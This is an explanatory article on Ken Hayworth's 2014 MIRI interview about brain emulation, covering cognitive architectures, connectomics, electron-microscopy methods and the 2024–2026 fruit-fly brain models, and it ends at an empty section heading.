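# Ken Hayworth's 2014 MIRI Interview on Brain Emulation and Brain Preservation

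## Who spoke, what was asked and what Hayworth claimed

Whole brain emulation (WBE) means running a computer model of a particular brain that reproduces its internal workings closely enough to behave as the original would. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. On 9 September 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, published an interview on the subject with Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who builds machines for imaging brain tissue. *Ken Hayworth on brain emulation prospects* consists of five questions from Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, and Hayworth's long answers. Hayworth argued that scientists will understand the brain deeply before they can copy a human one into a computer. He was sure that they would eventually succeed, and he preferred to call the result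 "mind uploading", but he thought it "ludicrous" to expect significant progress toward it within a decade or two.

### Hayworth's background

Hayworth was an engineer before he became a neuroscientist. According to Goldstein's magazine profile *The Strange Neuroscience of Immortality* (2012), he earned a computer science degree, designed gyroscopes for spacecraft at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and left in 2003 for a doctorate at the University of Southern California. His official research there concerned human vision, but in his garage he used $10,000 of his own money to build the first version of a machine that cuts brain tissue into extremely thin slices and collects them on tape for an electron microscope. His work on the machine led him to Harvard and then to Janelia Farm, a Howard Hughes Medical Institute research campus in Virginia, where he was a senior scientist when Muehlhauser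 interviewed him.

He was also president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, which he co-founded and which offers a prize for preserving a large mammal's brain in fine detail. The foundation's official biography, *Kenneth Hayworth*, describes him as "a vocal advocate for brain preservation and mind uploading". In *Killed by bad philosophy*, Hayworth (2010) presented preservation followed by uploading as a cure for death, and he told Goldstein that he wanted the procedure for himself. Colleagues respected his engineering more than this ambition. One at Janelia told him that his interest in uploading was "a significant negative", which delayed his hiring. Olaf Sporns, the neuroscientist who named connectomics and sat on the foundation's advisory board, called uploading "a fundamentally flawed idea".

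So Hayworth had a personal stake, though it is hard to say which way it would bias him. Someone who hopes to live on in a computer has a motive to think uploading is feasible, but much less of a motive to think it is near, since the point of preserving a brain is to wait for the technology.

### Why an AI institute asked about brains

MIRI interviewed experts on many subjects. One of its newsletters lists an interview on brain emulation alongside others on the mathematical universe and hybrid systems control. MIRI reported 16 interviews for 2013 (*2013 in review*, 2014) and 54 for 2014 (*2014 review*, 2015). The interview with Hayworth came late in the series. In mid-2014 MIRI had decided to give such interviews a lower priority because of "apparent diminishing returns".

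Muehlhauser did not explain why emulation mattered to MIRI, but the reason is clear from the institute's earlier work. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a 2011 talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon asked whether emulation might offer a safer route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Emulated people would be relatively well understood and would have human values. They could also run fast. If the leading project had a four-year head start and its emulations ran a thousand times faster than a biological brain, they would have four thousand years of working time to design safety measures.

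Salamon thought the difficulty was that emulation needs hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, all of which also speed up brain-like AI. Support for emulation around the institute seems to have declined. Salamon says in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* that in an informal poll at a 2009 workshop, the vast majority of participants thought emulation was the safer route to AGI. But the best guess of a 2011 workshop was that humanity should not accelerate the technology, because doing so would probably bring machine superintelligence sooner. Commenters quote this conclusion in *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, an online discussion of the workshop's report. MIRI (2014) released the video and transcript of Salamon's talk that January, so the question was still under discussion when Muehlhauser interviewed the neuroscientists.

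The companion piece, from March 2014, is Muehlhauser's interview with Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who founded the nonprofit Carboncopies to promote brain emulation. Muehlhauser asked Koene two of the questions he later asked Hayworth.

### Neurons, connectomes and emulation

A neuron is a cell that takes in signals through branches called dendrites and sends electrical pulses down a fibre called an axon. At a synapse, the junction between two neurons, the pulse in one cell alters the activity of the next, usually by releasing a chemical. A human brain has an estimated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, according to Air & Space Magazine's *The Quest to Upload Your Mind Into the Digital Space*.

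A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, synapse by synapse, and connectomics is the field that makes such maps. When Hayworth spoke, the standard example of a complete connectome was that of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and some 7,000 synapses. Goldstein reports that mapping them took a dozen years. There are now several connectomes for the adult fruit fly, as Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues note in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. To make one, researchers fix the brain chemically, cut it into sections often tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and photograph each section with an electron microscope. Software then follows every neuron from image to image, and people correct its mistakes. The images show the wiring well but reveal little about the molecules that determine how strongly a synapse acts or how readily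 a neuron fires.

A connectome is therefore not yet an emulation, and an emulation is more than a good imitation. The distinction comes from Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a report usually known as the Roadmap, which grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford that Hayworth attended. They describe a system by a state x that changes from one moment to the next under a rule f, given inputs I, and that produces outputs O through a second function g:

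x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

One system simulates another if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the other if their states can also be matched one to one so that both systems change by the same rule. Brains are probably chaotic, so no model could track one exactly for long. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise.

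Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would instead retrieve the memory or report that it was missing.

Hayworth divided the work into technologies to "preserve, scan, and simulate a person's brain". Preserving means fixing the tissue so that its neurons and synapses stay in place after death. Scanning means cutting and imaging the tissue, which destroys the brain, and simulating means running the model built from those images. Sandberg and Bostrom treat preservation as part of scanning, and they make interpreting the images, or turning them into a working software model, a separate capability. Zanichelli and colleagues begin earlier, with recordings from living brains,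 because wiring alone does not determine the firing rates and synaptic properties that a model needs. Koene made much the same point in his interview with Muehlhauser. Hayworth's list has no recording stage, so even if preserving and scanning succeeded completely, it would still be uncertain whether the simulation would work.

### What would count as success

In his fourth question, Muehlhauser specified that by WBE he meant the Roadmap's success criterion 6a, "social role-fit emulation". This is one level on Sandberg and Bostrom's scale, which runs from an inventory of parts to the survival of a person.

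| Level | Name | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1a, 1b | Parts list; complete scan | An inventory of the brain's components; a high-resolution 3D image |
| 2 | Brain database | Scan and inventory combined, object by object |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | Basic brain-like activity, such as a sleeping or waking state |
| 4 | Species generic brain emulation | The full range of human behaviour and learning |
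| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity more like the original brain's than any other's, with most memories and skills |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | Ability to fill a social role, for example every task of a normally human job |
| 6b | Mind emulation | Subjective experience of the same kind as the original's |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | Being a continuation of the original person |

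An observer can check 6a by watching what the emulation does. Checking 6b or 6c also requires a theory of consciousness or of identity, and philosophers disagree about both. Muehlhauser could ask about feasibility alone by stopping at 6a. Sandberg and Bostrom support this approach, writing that emulation up to that level does not appear to need strong metaphysical assumptions.

The criterion is still loose. It could mean only competence in a particular role, or it could mean that people who knew the original could not tell the two apart by their answers. Sandberg and Bostrom thought 6a was hard to turn into a practical test and concentrated on levels 1 to 5. Hayworth did not keep to 6a. In his first answer, before Muehlhauser had specified a criterion, he described the goal as a simulation with the same memories, intelligence, personality and consciousness as the original, which is at least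 level 6b. He mentioned consciousness again in his closing remarks. When he called human emulation "almost unimaginably difficult", he may well have had a harder target in mind than the one Muehlhauser had set.

### The five exchanges

Muehlhauser first asked why Hayworth relied on ACT-R, a general computational framework psychologists use to model human thought, when Anders Sandberg expected to succeed by copying low-level brain function exactly. Hayworth replied that philosophers want to show, with the fewest assumptions, that uploading is possible, while someone who intends to build it must start from the field's best theories.

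Muehlhauser then doubted that ACT-R had much of a following, because he could not find it in two large neuroscience reference works. Hayworth counted 1,035 publications on its website but conceded that most neuroscientists he had met had never heard of it. He blamed this on how separate neuroscience is from cognitive science.

Muehlhauser asked how well specified ACT-R was and whether it had ever made a surprising quantitative prediction that turned out correct. Hayworth cited a 2008 study in which John Anderson, ACT-R's creator, and colleagues used an ACT-R model to predict brain-scan activity as well as behaviour. He added that novel predictions were the wrong test for a theory whose purpose is to summarise existing knowledge in cognitive science.

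The fourth question concerned the Roadmap's estimates of how likely various biological complications, such as glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and unknown ion channels, are to matter. Muehlhauser asked which estimate Hayworth disputed most. Hayworth named none and objected instead to the Roadmap's more basic hypothesis that emulation needs little understanding of the brain as a whole. Koene, asked about the same estimates in March, had accepted most of them but complained that the report was not a roadmap because it contained no concrete plan.

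Finally, Muehlhauser asked for tractable projects that could show substantial progress toward WBE in ten years. Hayworth proposed preparing an entire mouse brain for electron microscopy and building a "farm" of cheap microscopes to image large regions of it. He ended this answer with the remark about "ludicrous" expectations. That remark is consistent with his proposal only if the mouse project counts as progress in neuroscience but not yet as significant progress toward human emulation. Hayworth did not say where he would draw that line.

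### Omissions and testable claims

Hayworth gives no date for human emulation in the interview. Muehlhauser did not ask for one, although he had asked Koene when scientists would emulate a fruit fly's brain, and Hayworth had been willing to discuss dates with Goldstein two years earlier. Neither Hayworth nor Muehlhauser compares emulation with de novo AI, meaning AI that people design or train from scratch. Artificial intelligence comes up once, in a list of fields that overlap with cognitive science. Any conclusion about whether emulation or de novo AI will arrive first is therefore an inference from Hayworth's remarks.

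The interview also doesn't discuss preserving people at length, although Hayworth had started a foundation and written an essay for that cause. Muehlhauser mentions preservation in his introduction as one of the technologies that uploading requires, and it also comes up as a laboratory step in preparing tissue for the microscope.

Hayworth did commit himself to a number of claims that evidence can support or undermine:

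1. Scientists will understand the brain deeply, at every level, well before they have the technology to emulate a human one.
2. By that time they will know which biological details a model can omit, from experiments much simpler than emulation itself. Hayworth's deliberately controversial example was a group of inhibitory neurons that limit how many other cells are active at once, an effect that a programmer could impose directly.
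3. ACT-R is the best available model of the human mind at the computational level, and neural networks of a familiar kind could carry out its operations.
4. Progress toward emulation in the ten years from 2014 will probably depend on progress in connectomics.
5. Finer images, from a microscope that removes less than five nanometres of tissue between pictures, will together with better software make the tracing of neurons fully automatic, provided that the tissue is well preserved and stained.
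6. With enough money, researchers could within ten years preserve, stain and cut up a whole mouse brain without losing any of the wiring, and mass-produce the microscopes to image it. If nobody funds the project, its absence refutes nothing.
7. Maps of circuits across a single mouse brain will begin to reveal the rudiments of the symbol-level operations that models like ACT-R predict.
8. Significant progress toward human emulation will not come by 2024, or even by 2034.

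## Theory: must the mind be understood before a brain is emulated?

Hayworth accepts that someone could copy a brain without knowing how it works, but he doubts that anyone will do it that way. He was questioning Sandberg and Bostrom's hypothesis that an emulation needs only a database of low-level facts about the brain and the local rules by which its state changes from moment to moment. Scientists could learn how every piece of cortex is wired and how it responds to signals without learning why it is arranged that way, and a correct model would still behave like the original. In *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, Sandberg (2013) describes the aim as copying biological intelligence "without necessarily understanding it".

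### Where detail stops mattering

The hypothesis depends on what physicists call scale separation. One can predict how the modes of light in a laser grow and decay without following each atom, but one can't ignore the small eddies in a turbulent fluid, because they keep disturbing the large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain has some level that can be emulated without tracking the details below it. If that level is the synapse, a simple rule for signal strength could replace the detailed chemistry, and the emulation would still reproduce everything above the synapse correctly. They say whole brain emulation is infeasible if no such level exists.

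*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* lists eleven possible levels of detail for emulating a brain, from "classic AI" modules at the top to quantum interactions at the bottom. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, most participants chose something between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track chemical concentrations inside each cell. Two were more hopeful about higher-level models, and two thought that some protein-level detail might be necessary at first. A coarser model needs less computing power, but its builders must understand more about the brain, because they have to know what each large component computes.

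Hayworth would rather understand how the mind works than copy a brain without that understanding. He told Muehlhauser that people who wanted to prove heavier-than-air flight was possible could point to birds and propose copying their flapping, but the Wright brothers needed to know about lift, drag and thrust. The analogy is useful but limited, because the Wrights were not trying to reproduce a particular bird, and they could not have learned from aerodynamics where that bird had its nest. General principles may help an uploader know what to look for in a brain, but the person's memories still have to be read from the tissue.

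Hayworth also argues that a complete theory of how the brain produces a mind needs at least four levels of description:

1. Philosophical theories of consciousness and the self.
2. Cognitive architectures, such as ACT-R.
3. Abstract neural networks for memory, perception and learning.
4. Electrical and molecular models of real neurons.

He says that leaving out the middle levels would be like explaining Microsoft Word transistor by transistor. This is a fair point about explanation, but copying is a different task. A programmer who writes an accurate emulator of an old computer can run its word processor without having read any of the word processor's code. The programmer needs the specification of the computer's processor, though, and nobody has an equivalent for the brain. Someone must discover which properties of a neuron correspond to the bits and which correspond to the underlying electronics,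 which an emulator can ignore.

Sandberg and Bostrom agree with much of this, writing that emulation is impossible without some functional understanding, both to recognise relevant data and to test the result. They expect the builders of an emulation to understand low-level processes broadly but to remain far from a full account of thought, whereas Hayworth expects deep understanding at every level. The two sides therefore disagree about how much understanding will come first, and Hayworth relies heavily on ACT-R to argue that it will be a lot.

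### How ACT-R adds three and four

ACT-R divides the mind into modules for seeing, moving, remembering and tracking goals. Each module communicates through a buffer, a small set of slots that hold symbols. Declarative memory stores facts as "chunks", such as *3 + 4 = 7*. Production rules have the form "if the buffers contain this, do that". A rule can write a symbol into a slot, copy one from another slot or request a fact from memory. The modules run in parallel, but only one rule can fire at a time, and each firing takes about 50 milliseconds.

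Retrieving a fact takes longer if the person has seldom used it. In ACT-R's standard equations, a fact has an activation A that depends on how long ago each of its n past uses occurred (t₁, t₂ and so on, in seconds). Leaving out the terms for context and random noise, the activation and the retrieval time T are:

A = ln(t₁^−0.5 + t₂^−0.5 + … + tₙ^−0.5)

T = F × e^(−A)

F is a constant that modellers fit to data. If F is 0.6 seconds and someone has used *3 + 4 = 7* 27 times, all about 100 seconds ago, each use contributes 100^−0.5, or 0.1. A is then ln(2.7), or about 1, and T is 0.6/2.7, or 222 ms. The whole task might run as follows, assuming 200 ms for seeing and for starting to speak.

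| Step | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | The visual module puts "3 + 4" in its buffer | 200 ms |
| Rule 1 | If the visual buffer holds a sum, copy it to the goal buffer | 50 ms |
| Rule 2 | If the goal is a sum with no answer, request a matching fact | 50 ms |
| Retrieval | Memory returns *3 + 4 = 7* | 222 ms |
| Rule 3 | If the fact matches the goal, send its answer to the speech module | 50 ms |
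| Speaking | The speech module starts to say "seven" | 200 ms |

The total is 772 ms. With ten past uses instead of 27, A would be zero, retrieval would take 600 ms and the full answer would take 1,150 ms. Psychologists can check these differences against people's response times. The equations still leave a large gap for an uploader, because they describe a person as a collection of facts, rules and strengths without showing how neurons store any of them.

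### Building symbols out of neurons

Hayworth considered the connection between cognitive architectures and neural networks one of the weakest in his hierarchy. He tried to strengthen it in *Dynamically Partitionable Autoassociative Networks as a Solution to the Neural Binding Problem* (2012). The binding problem is how neurons represent which property belongs to which thing. Suppose five neurons represent colour, with the pattern 10001 for red and 01100 for blue. Seeing a red circle beside a blue square would activate both patterns at once, giving 11101, which is neither colour and has no link to either shape.

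A programmer would give each object its own colour variable. The standard objection to brains doing the same is that two separate groups of neurons would develop different codes for red. If a child learned to say "red" from the activity of one group, what it learned would not transfer to the other.

Hayworth's solution is to train all the groups together as one large network with a stable pattern for each symbol. A network of this kind settles into the nearest stored pattern when it starts close to one. Each group's share of the "red" pattern then serves as that group's own code for red. After training, the brain switches off the synapses between groups, so that each group can act as a separate buffer. To copy a symbol from buffer *a* to buffer *b*, it clears *b* and briefly switches the synapses from *a* to *b* back on, and *b* settles into the matching share of the same pattern. To test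 whether two buffers hold the same symbol, it computes an energy across the synapses that join them:

E = −Σ wᵢⱼ xᵢ xⱼ

Here xᵢ is the activity of a neuron in *a*, xⱼ is the activity of a neuron in *b*, and wᵢⱼ is the strength of the synapse between them. The energy is low only when both buffers hold parts of the same stored pattern. A single neuron can then act as a production rule. It fires when the right symbols and matches are present, and switches on particular blocks of synapses.

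Hayworth tested the design on one of the simplest ACT-R models, which counts from one number to another. Seven buffers of 100 simulated neurons each, trained on 11 symbols, counted from two to seven. The "start" rule fired once, "increment" five times and "stop" once, just as in the ordinary ACT-R program. But the number facts came from a conventional look-up table instead of synapses, and he left open how real neurons could learn to detect matches. The simulation shows that a network can perform ACT-R's basic operations, but not that the brain performs them this way.

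Other designs can also bind symbols. Van der Velde and de Kamps argue in *The necessity of connection structures in neural models of variable binding* (2015) that any workable model must use existing connections, including rival models in which neurons mark a binding by firing in step. That supports Hayworth's general approach. But their own "neural blackboard" binds words into sentences by opening gates between groups of neurons, and doesn't need Hayworth's global patterns. The two proposals imply different circuits, so detailed wiring diagrams might eventually help decide between them.

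### How good is the evidence for ACT-R?

Muehlhauser questioned ACT-R's standing among neuroscientists and its record of prediction. Hayworth answered the first doubt by pointing out that ACT-R belongs to cognitive science, which describes symbols and procedures rather than neurons. His count of over a thousand publications shows that many researchers find the framework useful, but not that it is true. Its absence from two huge neuroscience reference works suggests that the people who would have to build an emulation were working without it.

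The doubt about prediction is harder to answer, because researchers write their own models within ACT-R, and by choosing the rules and facts they can fit a great many results. Hayworth replied that the shared settings limit this freedom, since nobody may change the 50 ms per rule to make a particular model fit. His best example of a successful prediction was the 2008 brain-scan study "A Central Circuit of the Mind". ACT-R's developers had worked for years without such scans, so by Hayworth's account the study tested the theory on evidence that had not shaped it. The test was still coarse, because functional MRI cannot resolve individual neurons and many different circuits could produce the same activity across a region.

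He also credited ACT-R with predicting, from its inception, that people learn facts and skills in different ways. Soar, a rival architecture that grew out of Allen Newell's work, stored all knowledge as rules, and Hayworth told Muehlhauser that this mistake was why it lost favour with cognitive scientists. Soar's developers later added separate memories for facts and past episodes, which suggests that rules alone were inadequate, but Hayworth offered no evidence that this was why researchers abandoned it. The prediction was also less surprising than he implied, because Brenda Milner had reported in 1962, well before ACT-R or its predecessors, that the amnesic patient H.M. improved at a drawing task he could not remember practising.

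Hayworth preferred to judge ACT-R as a summary of its field, and he noted that it had dropped its original method of matching rules because neural networks could not plausibly carry it out. This revision is to ACT-R's credit, but it makes the theory a less secure guide to what a brain scan should capture. Hayworth is more guarded in *An argument for the scientific and technical plausibility of mind uploading* (2015) than in the interview. He compares ACT-R to the standard model in physics but grants that ACT-R is neither complete nor universally accepted in its details.

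### Which details can an emulation omit?

Muehlhauser asked Hayworth to dispute the Roadmap's estimates of possible complications, which are listed below. The ratings are informal and date from 2008.

| Complication | Likely to be necessary? | Difficulty if so |
|---|---|---|
| Changing synapses; unknown transmitters, modulators and ion channels | Very likely | Minor |
| Spinal cord | Likely | Minor |
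| Chemical signals that diffuse between cells; body chemistry; new and remodelled neurons | Somewhat likely | Medium |
| Glia | Possible | Minor |
| Electrical fields acting on neighbouring neurons | Possible | Medium |
| Activity under way at the moment of scanning; quantum or analog computation | Very unlikely | Profound |
| True randomness | Very unlikely | Medium to profound |

The pattern is convenient for emulation, since Sandberg and Bostrom thought the worst problems were the least likely to arise. Even a "minor" problem could be demanding, though. If glia process information in fine detail, including them would multiply the storage requirement by at least ten.

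Hayworth expected experiments to settle such questions before anyone attempts a human emulation. He gave the example of the cortex's inhibitory neurons, which a programmer could replace with a direct limit on how many excitatory cells fire. Out of 10,000 excitatory cells, say, the program might let only the 200 with the strongest input fire at each step.

Such a rule would get the number of active cells right but lose any effect that depends on which inhibitory cell acts on which target, or how quickly. On the scale that Zanichelli and colleagues use to grade brain models, a model scores higher for distinguishing subclasses of inhibitory neuron than for only separating inhibitory from excitatory cells. Hayworth's shortcut would remove the inhibitory cells altogether. But Sandberg and Bostrom allow different levels of detail in different parts of an emulation, and the shortcut is acceptable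 if the differences it erases don't affect thought or behaviour.

Hayworth differs from Sandberg and Bostrom mainly over when anyone will know which shortcuts are acceptable. Hayworth said that "we will know for sure" by the time a human emulation is possible. Sandberg and Bostrom suspect that early emulations may need more detail than later ones, because their builders will not yet have enough experience to tell what is necessary. In that case, the first builders would copy details without knowing whether they mattered, and simplify later.

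Some experiments support Hayworth's view that much of what matters is in the connections. He describes one in which researchers gave mice a light-sensitive protein that collected only at recently enlarged synapses in the motor cortex. A flash of light shrank those synapses, and the mice got worse at a task they had just learned, relative to a control task. This is good evidence that the synapses were necessary for the skill, but it doesn't show whether a model with only the right synapses would also have the skill.

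In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues, who list Hayworth among the experts they consulted, called the question of which biological details a faithful emulation requires "central" and "unresolved". Their candidates include glia, hormones, the rules by which synapses change, and gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. They propose gathering complete data on worms, fish larvae and flies, then testing which details a model needs. This is close to the programme Hayworth had in mind, but no method yet records more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once with single-cell resolution. The best figures are about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and half the neurons in *C. elegans*, so researchers cannot check a simplified model against the complete activity of even a worm. Success in a fly would also leave some doubt about details that affect only human memory or personality.

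### What the fly models have shown

The adult fruit fly has provided the most revealing test so far of how much wiring alone can explain. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model based on a connectome of 139,255 neurons. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, gradually leaks charge and fires when it reaches a threshold. The number of synapses between two neurons determines how strongly they are connected. According to Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, the model leaves out differences in cell shape, neurotransmitter dynamics and much else, yet it could predict which neurons respond to stimuli and identify pathways for feeding and grooming. Futurism quotes the paper's finding that activating the model's sugar- or water-sensing neurons predicted which neurons a fly needs to start feeding.

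This is encouraging for the Roadmap, because the researchers got useful predictions from a database and a simple local rule, without a theory of the fly's mind. It is also mildly encouraging for Hayworth's shortcuts, since the model omits so much. But predicting which neurons respond to sugar is far from reproducing what a particular fly has learned. A second model from 2024, by Janne Lappalainen and colleagues, matched recordings from the fly's visual system across dozens of experiments. Its builders trained it on a visual task, using a circuit template drawn from the connectome, so it does not represent any individual fly either.

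In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems went much further in its claims. Its chief executive, Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, announced that Shiu's neuron model was controlling a simulated body with "91% behavior accuracy". Shiu had become Eon's head of engineering, and he is also a co-author of the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues. The system worked in a loop:

1. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activated sensory neurons in the model.
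2. The model ran for 15 ms.
3. Software read the activity of a few hand-picked neurons and translated it into commands such as "walk forward", "turn left" or "groom".
4. Ready-made controllers in the body model carried out the command, which changed what the fly sensed next.

The brain model therefore only selected among a few behaviors, and walking was already built into the body. In a real fly, some 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, turn commands into leg movements, and Eon simulated none of them. Preserving Hope points out that a three-line script (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. The brain activity shown beside the fly came from the Lappalainen model, and Eon itself called that activity "somewhat decorative". Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly*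 (2026) describes the fly as a work in progress. In a statement on X, Hayworth called the "fly upload" video misleading. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) was more favorable, describing the results as "very preliminary but essentially encouraging".

Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington soon showed that the walking proved little. They connected a simulated worm connectome to a fly's body and trained the combination to walk, as The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports. Shiu conceded that Eon's creation was "not a full blown copy of a fly". Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a simulated fly that walks and flies without a connectome, controlled by an artificial network trained on the movements of real flies.

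The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* concludes that an emulation has to match the original's internal activity, so a test must examine that activity. The foundation asks whether the digital fly's internal compass behaves like a real fly's, whether the digital fly shifts between states in the same way, and whether it carries an individual's memories. Neuroscientists can ask about the compass only because they already know that flies have one and roughly how it works. To this extent Hayworth is right that understanding has to come first, though this knowledge is about particular circuits and does not come from ACT-R.

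Muehlhauser's criterion, 6a, is less demanding because it requires only that an emulation fill a social role, and doing a human job is much harder to fake than walking to a piece of banana. Even so, if an emulated person turned out confused or forgetful, its builders would need to know a good deal about how memory works to identify which missing detail was responsible.

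## Laboratory work: preserving, cutting, imaging and tracing a brain

Hayworth proposed a ten-year project to build a tool for neuroscientists that he called a "connectome observatory". Its builders would preserve and stain one whole mouse brain, then divide it into cubes about 50 microns (50,000 nanometres) wide without losing any wiring at the cuts. They would also build several hundred cheap microscopes so that researchers could image whichever cubes interested them. One group might map the circuits for vision and another those for memory, and because both worked on the same brain, they could also follow the long fibres between the two regions. Hayworth told Muehlhauser that the project was "tractable over a ten year time frame" if somebody funded it.

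The microscope Hayworth had in mind was the focused ion beam scanning electron microscope (FIB-SEM). An electron beam images the face of a block of tissue, an ion beam removes a few nanometres, and the cycle repeats. Machines that slice with a diamond knife become unreliable below about 20 nm per slice. Some branches of neurons are less than 40 nm across, so a branch running parallel to the cut may show up in only one or two slices. A FIB-SEM can produce voxels (three-dimensional pixels) as small as 5 nm in every direction. In 2014 each machine cost more than a million dollars, and Hayworth thought engineers could simplify the design enough for mass production.

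### The size of the job

A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 mm³, which makes 4 million of Hayworth's cubes. At 5 nm, a cube is 10,000 voxels along each edge and contains 10¹² voxels, so the whole brain contains 4 × 10¹⁸. At one byte per voxel that is four exabytes, or four billion gigabytes. For 300 machines to image all of it in ten years, each would have to record:

4 × 10¹⁸ voxels ÷ (300 × 3.16 × 10⁸ seconds) ≈ 42 million voxels per second

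Real machines are much slower. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) report in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* that seven FIB-SEMs took 13 months to record 160 trillion voxels of a male fruit fly's nervous system. Each machine averaged about 670,000 voxels per second, including stoppages. At this speed, 300 machines would need more than 600 years to image a mouse brain.

Coarser images would take much less time. In *Enhanced FIB-SEM systems for large-volume 3D imaging* (2017), Xu, Hayworth and colleagues estimated that four machines could image a cubic millimetre in about three years, or 12 machine-years. They must have had larger voxels in mind, because they allowed five machine-years for a fly's brain, which has less than a tenth of that volume. On their estimate, 300 machines could image a mouse brain in 20 years.

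Hayworth did not ask for the whole brain. At the speed of the fly project, one machine would image a cube at 5 nm in 17 days, and 300 machines would image about 63,000 cubes in ten years. That is only 1.6% of the brain, but nearly a hundred times the volume of the fly's nervous system. Long fibres are harder to cover. An axon that travels 10 mm passes through at least 200 cubes, which one machine would need more than nine years to image, although the same images would also show all the other fibres in those cubes.

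### Staining and cutting

Electron microscopes need tissue stained with heavy metals. In 2014 the best protocols worked only on slabs less than 200 microns thick, and Hayworth knew of one researcher, Shawn Mikula, who was seriously trying to stain thicker tissue. The following year, Mikula and Winfried Denk published a method for staining a whole mouse brain, which solved the problem at least for a brain kept in one piece.

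Hayworth contributed a method for cutting the tissue. The ion beam leaves streaks and waves in blocks more than about 100 microns long, so large samples have to be cut up before imaging. Hard resin crumbles when a cold knife cuts it into thick slabs. In *Ultrastructurally-smooth thick partitioning and volume stitching for larger-scale connectomics* (2015), Hayworth, Xu and colleagues solved the crumbling problem with a diamond knife heated to about 60°C, lubricated with oil and vibrated ultrasonically. They cut brain tissue into slabs 20 microns thick, imaged neighbouring slabs separately, and used software to flatten the cut faces and join the images.

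Each cut destroyed about 30 nm of tissue. In a fly's brain, two people tried to follow 406 neuronal branches across a cut, and eight were ambiguous to at least one of them, a success rate of 98%. In mouse cortex, where the branches are thicker, the team followed all 200 they tried.

These are good results for a fly, whose neurons cross relatively few cuts, but they are less reassuring for a mouse. If every cut made 2% of fibres ambiguous, the chance of following an axon through 200 cuts would be 0.98²⁰⁰, or less than 2%. The 200 successes in mouse cortex cannot rule out a failure rate of 1%, and at that rate 87% of axons crossing 200 cuts would become ambiguous. These estimates are probably too pessimistic, because long axons are often thicker than the average branch, but "lossless" cutting into cubes still needs a much lower error rate than these tests could measure.

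Hayworth and colleagues also found that tissue tends to crack under the hot knife when it contains extra osmium, a metal that connectomics laboratories often use to increase contrast. Staining the slabs again after cutting improved the contrast of lightly stained tissue, though it was unclear whether this would help tissue already prepared for imaging. They cut some mouse cortex a second time, at right angles, into pillars 20 microns square. They believed that cubes were possible too, but they had cut only a few pillars, and an entire mouse brain would make 4 million cubes.

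### From half a fly's brain to a whole nervous system

The hot knife proved useful on flies. By 2017 Xu and colleagues had FIB-SEMs that could run for months, pausing safely whenever something failed, and a new use of the detector had made imaging about ten times faster. They also had evidence that finer depth resolution was worthwhile. In one column of the fly's visual system, FIB-SEM images revealed 50% more synaptic connections than images of 40 nm sections, and people reconstructed the neurons three to five times faster.

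Janelia's "hemibrain", which covers roughly half of the fly's central brain, followed in 2020, and *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* describes how the team made it. Janelia and its partners later mapped a male fly's brain and nerve cord, still joined at the neck. *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* explains that this nervous system was too large to image without milling artefacts, so the team cut it with the hot knife, making 31 slabs from the nerve cord and half of the neck alone. Hayworth co-authored the resulting map, which the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) calls the largest whole-brain connectome to date.

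Other groups mapped fly brains without his method. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* reports that the images behind FlyWire, the first connectome of a whole adult fly brain, came from ultrathin sections. For *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, researchers cut a female fly's brain and nerve cord into 7,010 sections and collected them on tape, which was also the general idea behind the machine Hayworth had built in his garage.

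| Map | Neurons | Imaging | Hot knife? | Human proofreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hemibrain (2020) | About 25,000 | FIB-SEM | Yes | More than 50 person-years |
| FlyWire, female brain (2024) | 139,255 | Transmission electron microscope, thin sections | No | Online community, then teams at Princeton and Cambridge |
| Female brain and nerve cord (2026) | About 160,000 | Transmission electron microscope, sections on tape | No | Same approach as FlyWire |
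| Male brain and nerve cord (2026) | About 166,700 | FIB-SEM, 8 nm voxels | Yes | 44 person-years |

Hayworth was right that his technique would work on a large scale, but it was not essential to mapping a fly. The "complete" map of the male fly also has gaps. Berg and colleagues proofread essentially every neuron they could trace, but many of the finest twigs remain unattached. Only 40% of the synaptic connections their software detected have both ends on proofread neurons. Two neurons with a strong connection usually share many synapses, so the map still shows the main pathways. However, anyone who wanted every synapse for an emulation would not yet have them, even for a fly.

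### The analysis gap

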